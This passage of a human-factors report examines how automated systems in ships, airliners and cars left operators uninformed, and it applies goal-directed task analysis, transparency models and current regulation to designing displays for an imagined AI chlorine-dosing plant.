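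By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the US regulator had issued instructions to use the cut-out switches, and the crew used them. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheels by hand against the force on the tail. They switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A message identifying MCAS might have helped them act sooner, but they also needed a trim control that worked at high speed.

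### Ford BlueCruise, 2024

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed. On certain mapped motorways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes eight days apart, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

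In San Antonio, the car hit a Honda in the middle lane at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died. The Honda had been in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. At long range the sensors could misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit.

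Automatic emergency braking was a separate function with no such cut-off. But Ford told the NTSB that at high speed and in the dark, it would not expect the system's confidence to be high enough to trigger braking for a stationary vehicle.

The driver later said that he had "definitely" been paying attention to the road. He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked towards the windscreen three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. A camera monitored his gaze, but it triggered an alert only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. During the last five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

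Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look at the screen for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds without getting an alert. The driver would be looking away from the road 96 per cent of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel about 160 metres between glances at it.

The instrument panel had a distinct symbol for hands-free driving, and nothing in the report suggests that the driver misunderstood which mode he was in. But the car did not tell him about a limit of that mode, which it could have done from its speed alone, with a message such as "Does not slow for stopped vehicles above 65 mph". A message about the stopped vehicle ahead would have been more useful, but the car could give one only if its sensors had detected the vehicle. In Philadelphia, where the relevant recorder worked, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence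 level. In San Antonio, the same type of recorder stored nothing about the crash, so nobody knows what the sensors detected or whether a collision warning sounded.

A notice about the limit might not have saved anyone in San Antonio, because a driver looking at a map may not read it. It could have helped earlier, when he was deciding how long he could safely look away. In a statement to CNN carried by KTVZ, Ford said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That finding is compatible with poor feedback, because the cruise control was following its design when it did not slow down, and the manual did not describe that part of the design.

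### Other causes and hindsight

The official reports do not blame any of these accidents on a display alone. In the Asiana case, the probable causes listed by the NTSB included the crew's failure to monitor their speed and their delay in aborting the landing. The contributing factors included fatigue, inadequate training in visual approaches, poor supervision by the instructor, and Boeing's and Asiana's descriptions of the automation. At Strasbourg, both pilots were new to the A320 and had changed their planned approach late, which gave them more to do in less time. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

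The NTSB found that training was a factor in the grounding of the Royal Majesty and that fatigue was not. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, had joined five and a half weeks earlier. He had learned the navigation system on the job over three weeks, along with his other duties and without an exam. The owners had not bought the manufacturer's classroom or simulator course, and no international rule required them to. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes overreliance on the automation, poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

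Those signs are a reason to doubt that one more indication would have been enough. The chief officer had seen a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but he did not confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away. Early in the next watch, lookouts told his successor, the second officer, about red lights that are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the report but did nothing. He never found the next buoy, but told the master that he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, and again he took no action.

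The NTSB attributed this to how convincing the map was. This suggests a warning on the map itself would have been more likely to work than one elsewhere, though the officers might still not have acted on it.

Asking which single piece of information was missing also encourages hindsight. A reader who knows that the ship will run aground sees "DR" as the important item on the screen, but the officers had looked at that screen on many voyages, for up to three years, without coming to harm. Anyone proposing a new warning should therefore ask how often it would have appeared on uneventful trips. If a ship had two short losses of signal a week and one serious antenna failure every three years, an alarm for every loss would sound more than 300 times for each serious failure. An alarm set to sound only after 15 minutes without a signal would skip most of the short losses and would still have given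 the crew of the Royal Majesty more than a day to respond.

A missing cue is not necessarily the main cause of an accident just because supplying it would have prevented the accident. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm was set to zero, the setting for use in port, instead of the usual three metres. The NTSB estimated that the correct setting might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. A better-protected cable or a proper comparison with Loran-C could also have prevented the accident. Since several different changes could each have prevented it, the fact that one of them could have does not show how much of the accident was due to poor feedback.

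Investigators also have to rely on incomplete and conflicting evidence. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 pm and 6 pm on the day of the grounding and found their positions about a mile apart. The difference should have been far larger by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been cross-checking the receivers properly. Official bodies can disagree too. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302, published in 2022, concentrated on MCAS and attributed the faulty sensor reading to an electrical problem. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor, and that the report gave too little attention to how the crew managed thrust and trim.

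### Accident counts

In *Automation in Aviation*, Gawron (2019) brought together a larger collection of accident analyses to see whether patterns recur. Because a collection of accidents leaves out flights on which automation prevented one, it cannot show how often automation causes accidents or whether flying would be safer with less automation.

The way researchers select accidents can also partly determine what they find. *Human / automation interaction accidents* identified 16 approach and landing accidents in two airline safety databases, selecting those in which operators had lost control of the automation because of "decision failures". It found that human deficiencies had contributed directly to many of the 16, which was almost inevitable given how they were selected. The list is more useful for comparing kinds of failure than for deciding between human error and poor design as causes.

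*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) examined a broader set of accidents, those in the NTSB's database involving aircraft from three major manufacturers. Over a 16-year period, the contribution of automation problems to total accidents was not statistically significant, while that of mechanical problems was (p = 0.04). This is evidence that automation was not driving the overall accident record of the 1980s and 1990s, but only weak evidence that it had no effect. The reported test implies only 16 data points, probably one for each year, so an effect would have had to be large to show up.

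Accident rates fell as automation spread. *Prioritizing Mitigations in Flight Path Management Accidents* gives the risk of a major accident as 0.329 per million flight hours in 1990 and 0.111 in 2009, a fall of about two-thirds, and attributes part of the improvement to automation. Chialastri, in *Automation in Aviation*, also calls automation one of the main causes of the improvement, but notes that it brought new types of accident. Engines, training and air traffic control also changed over those years, so the fall does not measure the benefit of automation. Still, the fall makes it implausible that the accidents in Gawron's collection outweigh all those that automation has prevented.

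Researchers can reduce the bias by studying normal operations as well as accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US aviation regulator, based its 29 findings and 18 recommendations on both safety and operational data. Comparable information about cars is harder to get. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, from the NTSB. US manufacturers must report serious crashes that involve partial automation, but only once they know about them. Ford reported 35 between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. The NTSB thinks the national data are probably incomplete, so a manufacturer may have a low count only because it hears about fewer crashes.

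### What carries over to AI

The functions that contributed to the ship and airliner accidents did not use machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules for the Royal Majesty's autopilot, the A320's descent modes, the 777's throttle and MCAS. BlueCruise probably did use machine learning, because camera systems that recognise vehicles, lane markings and a driver's gaze generally do. But Ford's engineers chose its 65 mph cut-off and five-second timer, and both are simple enough to state in one sentence of a manual.

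These accidents therefore show some ways AI systems can leave their operators uninformed, but not how often this will happen. Some of these ways do not depend on how the system works inside. For example, a language-model assistant that loses its connection to a live stock database might answer from last month's copy. If its answers look the same as before, its user is in the same position as the officers watching the Royal Majesty's map. Asking a second model to check the answer will not help if that model reads the same copy, just as the autopilot's alarm was useless once both position estimates came from the same instruments.

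Telling operators about a system's limits is harder when the system is learned. Ford knew the speed above which BlueCruise's cruise control would not respond to a stationary vehicle, and could have displayed it. The developers of a learned system would first have to measure the conditions in which its performance drops, and measure them again after each update.

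## Deciding what the display must show

Feedback inventories and past accidents do not show everything the operator of a new AI system needs to know. Designers can fill many of the gaps by starting with the operator's decisions, including new ones such as whether to let the system continue, and working out what information each one requires.

### From goals to information

*Goal-directed task analysis* is a method for doing this. The analyst lists the operator's goals, then the decisions under each goal, then the information that each decision needs at the three levels of situation awareness. The analysis is the first stage of *situation-awareness-oriented design*. Designers then build a display around the results and measure whether it keeps operators aware of what they need to know. In the webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley presented the process as a systematic way to develop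 displays for AI systems, using automated driving in a Tesla as the example.

An operator's goals stay the same whatever the equipment does, but some tasks may disappear when an AI system takes over. For example, the operator may no longer have to check the chlorine analyser every hour, but still has to keep the water safe to drink.

Take an imaginary water plant with one operator per shift. An AI system sets the dose of chlorine, which enters the water at the start of a large tank. The water takes 40 minutes to pass through the tank, and an analyser at the outlet measures how much chlorine is left. The plant's own limits for that figure are 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and the AI system aims for 0.8. Part of the analysis might look like this:

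- **Goal: supply water that is safe to drink**
  - Keep the chlorine within limits
    - Is the dose right for the water coming in?
    - Should I stop water leaving the plant?
  - Keep a reliable controller in charge of the dose
    - Is the AI system fit to go on dosing?
    - Should I take over, and is there time?
  - Cover the plant alone
    - Can I leave the control room, and for how long?

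The analyst then takes each decision through the three levels. Suppose a storm has washed soil and leaves into the river, and the operator is asking whether the dose is right. She needs to perceive that the dose is 2.8 mg/L and that 0.8 mg/L is left at the outlet. She needs to comprehend that the water is using up the other 2.0 mg/L, when it normally uses 1.2, and that this figure is rising by 0.3 every hour. She needs to project that, if the trend continues, the pump will reach its maximum dose of 4.0 mg/L in four hours. The outlet reading will stay at 0.8 until the pump reaches that maximum. The chlorine will then start to fall, and water dosed an hour after that will leave the tank below the limit.

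The analyst should ask what operators would ideally know, even if the plant cannot measure it. This operator would like to know whether any harmful microbes have survived, but a laboratory culture takes about a day, so the chlorine reading and the time the water spends in the tank serve as substitutes. Listing both the ideal item and its substitutes reminds designers that the water can be unsafe even when the chlorine reading is normal.

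As with a feedback inventory, the analyst can observe and interview operators, which the National Academies recommend. This works less well for decisions about an AI system that nobody has supervised yet. The analyst can partly compensate by giving experienced operators invented failures to work through, with questions such as "The analyser has read 0.8 all night. What would make you doubt it?" The answers are still guesses about a job that does not exist yet, so the analysis should be repeated once people have done the job for a few months.

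### Three kinds of awareness

Operators asked what they need will probably talk mostly about the water, because that is what they know. In 2023 Endsley divided the awareness needed for work with AI into three kinds, which help show what such interviews leave out. *Taskwork awareness* is awareness of the process and its surroundings, *agent awareness* is awareness of the AI system itself, and *teamwork awareness* is awareness of how the human and the AI system divide and coordinate the work.

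*Ironies of artificial intelligence* gives what an AI system should make visible in a single list. The table below sorts that list using *Comments on AI Framework* (Endsley, 2022), a submission to the US standards institute NIST that separates what the AI "thinks is happening" from information on the AI itself. The last row also uses the National Academies' points about teams.

| Kind of awareness | What the operator needs to know | At the water plant |
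|---|---|---|
| Taskwork | What information the AI system has taken in, how it interprets that information and what it expects to happen, with sources, reliability and confidence | The chlorine reading, how much chlorine the water is using up and the forecast for the next few hours |
| Agent | Its state or mode, how well it is performing, whether it can handle the present and coming situations, and what it will do next | Dosing automatically, holding the target, outside its tested range if ammonia rises further, next change at 02:10 |
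| Teamwork | Current goals and plans, who is doing which function, how ready each is to do it, and how one's work affects the other's | The AI system sets the dose, the operator takes hand samples, and one is due by 03:00 |

Some items fit in more than one row. A dirty analyser, for example, is a fact about the plant, but it also affects how far the operator can rely on the AI system. Designers don't have to decide which row these items belong in, because the table is only meant to show whether they have overlooked a whole kind of information. The operator also has to know which jobs are hers, even if "team" may be too strong a word when the AI system is a program that adjusts a pump. She may assume that the AI system is checking the analyser when it is not.

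The list needs more than one entry for confidence. The National Academies, following earlier work by Endsley and Jones, distinguish uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen, and about whether an action will have the desired result. At the water plant, the analyser might be dirty, the extra chlorine use might come from ammonia or from leaves, the storm might not pass by morning, and a higher dose might not bring the chlorine back within limits. A figure of "93% confident" does not show which of these is in doubt, and the operator would take a hand sample if it were the analyser but watch the weather if it were the storm.

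### The agent-transparency model

Chen and colleagues proposed another way to organise a display in 2014, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the three levels of information that an agent should give:

- Level 1 is its current state, goals and plan.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
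- Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

The researchers applied the model to a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. At level 1, the display included the robot's location, resources and current goal. Level 2 added the main factor behind its plan, such as saving time, and level 3 added its expected resource use and arrival time. Participants predicted the robot's future state better when the display included level 3, but adding symbols for uncertainty did not improve their predictions further.

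Chen and colleagues drew on Endsley's three levels of awareness for their agent-transparency model, but level 2 of the model is the agent's reasoning, whereas Endsley's comprehension is the operator's understanding of the whole situation. An operator can follow the agent's reasoning and still misunderstand the situation. The model's levels are also independent of one another, so a designer can show the plan and the predicted outcome without the reasoning.

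The difference matters when the AI system has bad data. Suppose the storm has passed, the water is again using up 1.2 mg/L of chlorine, and the outlet analyser has drifted so that it reads 0.6 mg/L too high. To keep the reading at 0.8, the AI system cuts the dose from 2.0 to 1.4 mg/L. The water leaving the plant really contains 0.2 mg/L of chlorine, well below the limit of 0.5. A display of all three levels might give the plan as "hold the dose at 1.4", the reason as "chlorine on target" and the predicted outcome as "0.8 at the outlet". These are consistent and accurately describe what the program is doing, but the operator would learn nothing about the fault from them.

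Taskwork awareness requires information about the water itself, including information that the AI system does not use. A hand sample would show 0.2 mg/L of chlorine. Even without one, the operator could see that the water appeared to be using up only 0.6 mg/L, half the normal amount, although the river had not changed. She could then work out that raising the dose would not be enough and that she would first have to stop the supply, because the tank already held 40 minutes' worth of water with too little chlorine.

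The original agent-transparency model also had no separate category for the division of work. The 2018 paper extended the model to teamwork and the two-way exchange of information, which brings it closer to Endsley's scheme.

The model, however, gives reasoning a more prominent place. Operators may have no time to read reasons in fast-moving work, but Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who sees the constraints behind a plan may know that one of them does not matter. At the water plant, the AI system might be keeping the dose low because customers in one district complain about the taste. If the operator knows that the pipe to that district is shut for repairs, she can tell the system to ignore the complaints tonight. She has time to read the reason because this decision can wait a few minutes.

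Endsley's breakdown is therefore the better starting point for listing what the display must show, because it covers the process and how the work is divided as well as the AI system. The agent-transparency model helps fill in the entry for each planned action, which should normally give the plan, the reason and the expected result.

### The chlorine display

An analysis like this produces more items than one screen can hold, and the National Academies note that too much transparency information sometimes has a negative effect on some operators. Here, "always visible" means shown on the main screen without the operator doing anything. "One step away" means behind a single button in a fixed place, and "on request" means in a report or log that the operator has to look up.

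An item belongs on the main screen if the operator may have to act on it within minutes, or if she would have no reason to look for it. It can be one step away from the main screen if something there would prompt her to look. Items that help her judge the system in general, but not run the plant during her current shift, can be shown only when she asks for them.

| Item | Decision it serves | Awareness | Rank | Reason for the rank |
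|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine leaving the plant, with its limits and recent trend | Stop the supply? | Taskwork | Always visible | A late response sends unsafe water to customers |
| Chlorine used up by the water, beside its normal range | Is the dose right? | Taskwork | Always visible | It changes in a storm, or when the analyser drifts, while the main reading stays level |
| Forecast chlorine, and time until the pump reaches its maximum | Is there time to take over? Can I leave the room? | Taskwork | Always visible | The outlet analyser detects a wrong dose 40 minutes late |
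| Who or what is setting the dose | Do I have to set it? | Agent and teamwork | Always visible | An operator who is wrong about this has no reason to check |
| Age of the analyser reading, and its difference from the last hand sample | Is the AI system fit to go on? | Agent | Always visible | The AI system may treat a wrong reading as correct |
| Next change of dose, with its time | Should I take over? | Agent | Always visible | The operator can prevent the change only beforehand |
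| Jobs waiting for the operator, with deadlines | Can I leave the room? | Teamwork | Always visible | Nobody else on the shift will do them |
| Whether the water is within the range in which engineers tested the AI system | Is it fit to go on? | Agent | One step away; on the main screen when the answer is no | The answer is nearly always yes |
| Main reasons for the latest change of dose | Is the dose right? | Agent | One step away | An unexpected change on the main screen prompts the question |
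| Flow, temperature and ammonia readings, with their ages | Is the dose right? | Taskwork and agent | One step away | They help to trace a problem that the main screen has already revealed |
| Chlorine in store | Do I need to order more? | Taskwork | One step away; alert at five days' supply | It changes over days |
| Forecast errors over the past month | How far should I rely on the forecasts? | Agent | On request | It is most useful between shifts |
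| What changed in the latest software update | What might it do differently? | Agent | On request; on the main screen for each operator's first shift afterwards | It matters most before the operator has seen the new version at work |
| Full record of readings and doses | What went wrong? | Taskwork | On request | Investigators need it after the event |

Having only one operator affects several of these ranks. With two operators, one could watch the screen while the other took a sample, and the list of waiting jobs could be one step away. Here, a trip to the sampling point takes 25 minutes, and nobody watches the screen during that time. The operator can go if the forecast stays within limits for the next five hours, but this doesn't prove that she has five hours, because the forecast depends on the analyser she is going to check. A portable screen with the seven always-visible items would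 let her keep watching while she walked.

A single green light for "all normal" can't replace the seven items, even if it would be easier to read, because it works only for faults that the system can detect. It would have stayed green while the analyser drifted. Operators can also miss information that is always visible. The letters "DR" were on the Royal Majesty's receiver throughout the voyage, and nobody noticed them. The items in the table that can turn from normal to dangerous therefore also need an alert.

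The ranks are judgements, and plant operators might reasonably change some of them. The National Academies' open research questions include whether operators should get each type of transparency information continuously, in sequence or on demand. A designer could test the ranks in a simulator by making the analyser's readings drift and timing how long operators take to suspect the analyser.

A list of requirements from other fields is a useful check on the finished table. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, extracted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorted them into six main categories and 21 subcategories. The main categories cover:

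- sharing information;
- control and coordination;
- communication and decision support;
- safety and risk;
- monitoring the team's performance;
- the team's capabilities and the human's authority.

The performance category includes monitoring of the human by the machine, which the chlorine table omits. If the only operator falls ill, no display will help, but the machine could prompt her at intervals to confirm that she is there and phone a manager at home if she does not respond. The control category includes the human's authority to restart a system after a failure, and the table also omits who may switch the AI system back on.

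The researchers tried the taxonomy on 448 other requirements from 19 sources and could classify 412 (92 per cent). Five specialists also evaluated it. These results suggest that the categories are broad enough to expose gaps in a specification, but not that a system that covers every category will keep its operator informed.

### What the law requires

The binding rules below mostly state what operators must be able to do, and leave the manufacturer to work out which information makes that possible. None of them contains a table like the one for the chlorine plant.

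Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. An overseer could hardly monitor a dosing system without seeing its mode, the age of its data and its next action, although the article does not specifically require a display of these.

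Article 14 is law, but its duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water. The recitals of the Act as adopted in 2024 describe such components as protecting people or infrastructure without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. A program that shuts off unsafe water fits this description well, but one that sets the everyday dose may not, because the plant cannot run without dosing. The provider of a dosing program would therefore need legal advice on whether Article 14 applies.

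Aviation law is closer to goal-directed task analysis. The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1302 covers equipment that the crew of a large aircraft use on the flight deck. Manufacturers seeking approval under it must give the crew the information they need for their defined tasks, in a form that suits the urgency, frequency and duration of those tasks. The equipment's behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous where it matters to the operation, and the crew must be able to intervene. Another rule, 25.1329, covers the display of autopilot modes. Europe's certification specifications contain very similar text, and they bind a manufacturer when they form part of the basis for approving an aircraft. Regulators' advisory material describes ways to comply, but manufacturers may propose others.

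Neither text was written with machine learning in mind. Researchers are working on more specific requirements, for example in the 2025 paper *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, but such papers have no legal force.

US nuclear law goes further by ranking information. For the reactor applications it covers, 10 CFR 50.34(f), a rule written after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, requires a console that displays a minimum set of parameters for the plant's safety status. The console must also show a full range of important parameters and trends on demand, and indicate when the plant is approaching or exceeding its limits. The chlorine table follows the same pattern, with a few items always in view, more available on demand, and alerts for limits. A 2025 presidential order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise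 its regulations by November 2026, so applicants need to check the current wording.

The Commission's staff use its detailed guidance on control rooms, NUREG-0700 and NUREG-0711, to review applications. NUREG-0700 contains guidelines for displays, alarms and controls, and NUREG-0711 covers the design process, including an analysis of the operators' tasks before anyone designs the screens. The guidance is not binding in itself, but an applicant who takes another approach has to convince the staff that it is adequate, so in practice the guidance has more influence than most advice.

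### What professional guidance recommends

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the guidance that best fits the chlorine plant. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued it in December 2025 with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Companies can choose whether to follow the guidance.

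The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest adding points at which a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state. At the chlorine plant, for example, any dose change of more than 0.5 mg/L could wait for the operator's approval. She would then need to know the proposed dose, the reason for it and how long the change can safely wait. The plant would also need a rule for what happens if nobody answers, for example because she is away taking a sample.

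CISA and its partners also prefer monitoring information to appear within the operators' existing screens. Their example is a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, but the reason applies equally to chlorine, since a separate AI screen would give a single operator one more thing to watch. They advise plants to set thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system, so the item "who or what is setting the dose" must be able to show that system as well as the AI system and the operator.

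Advice from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a US-based professional association, is less specific to industry but more specific about displays. HFES's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America’s AI Leadership* made 11 recommendations to the US government in 2025. They contain words such as "must" and "shall", but they are proposals for what the government should require. The sixth recommendation would have AI systems in safety-critical uses show, while in use:

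- how well they can handle the current and upcoming situations;
- their current mode and their assessment of the situation;
- the reliability of the data or sensors that feed them;
- their confidence in their assessments and recommendations.

The next three recommendations are to test with representative users, to give noticeable and timely alerts when someone has to step in, and to provide a safe state that the system reverts to when it fails. The tests would have to allow for operators who are distracted or not very alert, as someone working a night shift alone could realistically be.

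The sixth recommendation leaves out what the system will do next, although Endsley's lists include projected actions. A chlorine display that followed only that recommendation could show the mode, the analyser's reliability and the system's confidence without warning operators that the system would halve the dose at 02:10. Designers who use the recommendation as a checklist should add upcoming actions to it.

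## Showing the operating mode

The chlorine display always shows "who or what is setting the dose". Displaying the correct mode doesn't ensure that operators keep track of it. Airliners have shown their autopilot modes on screen for decades, and pilots still lose track of them.

### More ways to make a mode error

Researchers first studied mode errors in devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user presses a key. The user gives a command in the wrong mode, sees an odd result and undoes it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this account is inadequate for automation that people supervise. Such automation has more modes, the modes interact, and some change without a command.

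Their main example was the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from take-off to landing. It gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots had to know how each one worked, when to use it, how to switch smoothly to another and which one was active. This extra work tended to come when they were already busy.

When modes interact, the same action can have different results at different moments. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. Pilots could put the aircraft into a mode called "open descent" in three ways. Two involved pulling a knob, and the third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. In their account, the pilot did the third without realising how close he was to that target. In open descent the engines go to idle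 and the automation ignores any programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with idling engines.

Modes can also change when the aircraft reaches a programmed target or when the system protects it from an unsafe command. For example, if the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 sets too high a rate of climb, the system stops holding that rate and switches to a mode that maintains a safe airspeed.

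In systems like these, doing nothing can be a mode error. An autopilot in the wrong mode keeps flying the aircraft, whereas a word processor in the wrong mode causes no trouble until somebody types. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a report by the captain of a 737-700 who had set the aircraft to turn to a heading of 325 degrees. During the turn it flew through another aircraft's wake, and the automatic guidance changed from following the selected heading to a mode called "control wheel steering". Neither pilot noticed. The aircraft flew past the heading until a controller intervened, and ended up about 70 degrees off course. The pilots' error was failing to intervene, not pressing a wrong button. Sarter and Woods call this an error of omission, as opposed to one of commission.

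Their definition of *mode awareness* therefore includes being able to anticipate what the system will do, as well as track what it is doing now.

### What pilots knew about their modes

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots could do this by putting 20 of them through a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience with computerised cockpits, and six were about to finish training on them. Each flew a 737-300 trainer for an hour, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and air traffic control. An observer introduced failures, recorded what the pilots did and asked questions during quiet periods.

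Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse on questions about what the modes would do in less usual situations:

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed the power back up |
| Name the two main throttle labels that appear during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
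| Say at what height the go-around mode becomes available during landing | 5 knew |
| Leave the approach mode once it has captured the runway's radio signals | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Say what the system does if the selected rate of climb is too high | 11 could not |

Seven pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would bring the aircraft to it. This happened 11 times, nine of them among the six trainees. The button that activated the mode was usually on a different panel from the keyboard where they typed the target, which may have made pressing it easier to forget.

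The take-off result came from a question asked on the ground, so it measures knowledge rather than performance. Two pilots said they would have held the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. Twenty volunteers are too few to show how common each gap in knowledge is among pilots. But some pilots had been unaware of their gaps, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and the gaps were not confined to beginners.

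Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found similar gaps in a larger survey, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They asked airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected, and analysed 178 questionnaires. The easiest event was an aircraft overshooting the runway's radio beam after a sharp turn, for which 83 per cent of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. The figure fell to 49 per cent for an altitude change that arrived while the aircraft was capturing its previous target, as at Bangalore, and to 21 per cent for a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions.

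Some events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, which would have made the test harder. Even so, neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who did well. Pilots evidently do not pick up this knowledge just by flying, perhaps because the cockpit gives them little feedback to learn from.

### The flight mode annunciator

The *flight mode annunciator* is the part of an airliner's main flight display that shows the active modes. The generic version that Rosenkrans describes has one column for roll, which turns the aircraft, and another for pitch, which makes it climb or descend. Airliners typically show the automatic throttle's mode as well. The top line shows the *engaged* modes in green. The line below, in white, shows the *armed* modes, which will take over when their conditions are met.

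Suppose an aircraft is climbing at a fixed rate towards 10,000 feet on a heading chosen by the pilot. In plain words rather than the usual abbreviations, the annunciator might show:

| | Roll | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| **Engaged (green)** | Selected heading | Vertical speed |
| **Armed (white)** | | Capture selected altitude |

As the aircraft nears 10,000 feet, "capture selected altitude" moves up to the top line and turns green. The US aviation regulator advises manufacturers to draw attention to such changes, for example by drawing a box round the new label and flashing it for about ten seconds.

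The columns let a pilot look in one fixed place to see what is controlling the climb. The armed line shows in advance that the mode will change without anyone commanding it at the time. But wake turbulence or a protective function can change the mode without an armed label appearing first.

### Labels that pilots miss or misunderstand

Pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes even though a green box highlighted each one, according to a 2004 paper by Boeing researchers that Rosenkrans quotes. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused uncommanded changes to the vertical mode. The annunciator showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

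Eye-tracking helps explain these failures because it can show whether pilots looked at the label. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk Mumaw gave while at Boeing, describes a study of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines. Each pilot flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while cameras recorded where they looked. The researchers made false changes to the mode labels to see whether the pilots would notice. They were concerned that pilots choose a mode on one panel but have to check the result on another, and that some modes change without any action by the pilot.

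Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes a part of the flight in which the researchers put the vertical guidance into a mode labelled "VNAV ALT", which would keep the aircraft level when it was supposed to start descending. The pilots needed "VNAV PTH", which follows the programmed path down. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent. Nine of the other 16 looked at the "VNAV ALT" label and did nothing about it. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

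Making the label brighter would probably not have helped those nine, since they had already looked at it. They may not have taken it in, because people's minds wander and people can look straight at something without seeing it. Or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it implied. The two labels differ only in their last three letters, and neither states whether the aircraft will descend. "Level: will not descend" would be longer but would state the consequence.

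Pilots who discover the problem tend to do so late. Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, based on their own and others' studies, that crews mostly notice an automation surprise from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then, there may be too little time to recover.

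### Checking a cruise control for hidden states

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a mode surprise that Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher, had while driving. On a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 mph in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was engaged. He lifted his foot to slow down on the exit ramp. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control started driving the car again, and he lost control as the car sped into a junction, which was luckily empty.

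Andre and Degani modelled the cruise control as a set of states and the transitions between them. Their model can serve as a check that designers apply to any display:

1. List the system's internal states.
2. Group the states that look identical to the operator.
3. Apply each input and event to every state in a group.
4. Flag the group if its members respond differently in a way that the operator cares about.

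Andre and Degani argued that operators should be able to tell the system's state from the display alone, because someone who has to remember the last button press will sometimes forget it.

For step 1, the model has five states:

| State | Who controls the speed | How the car gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver | The driver turns the main switch off |
| 2. Ready | Driver | The driver turns the main switch on |
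| 3. Paused | Driver | The driver brakes, and the car keeps the set speed in memory |
| 4. Overridden | Driver, for now | The driver presses the accelerator to go faster than the set speed |
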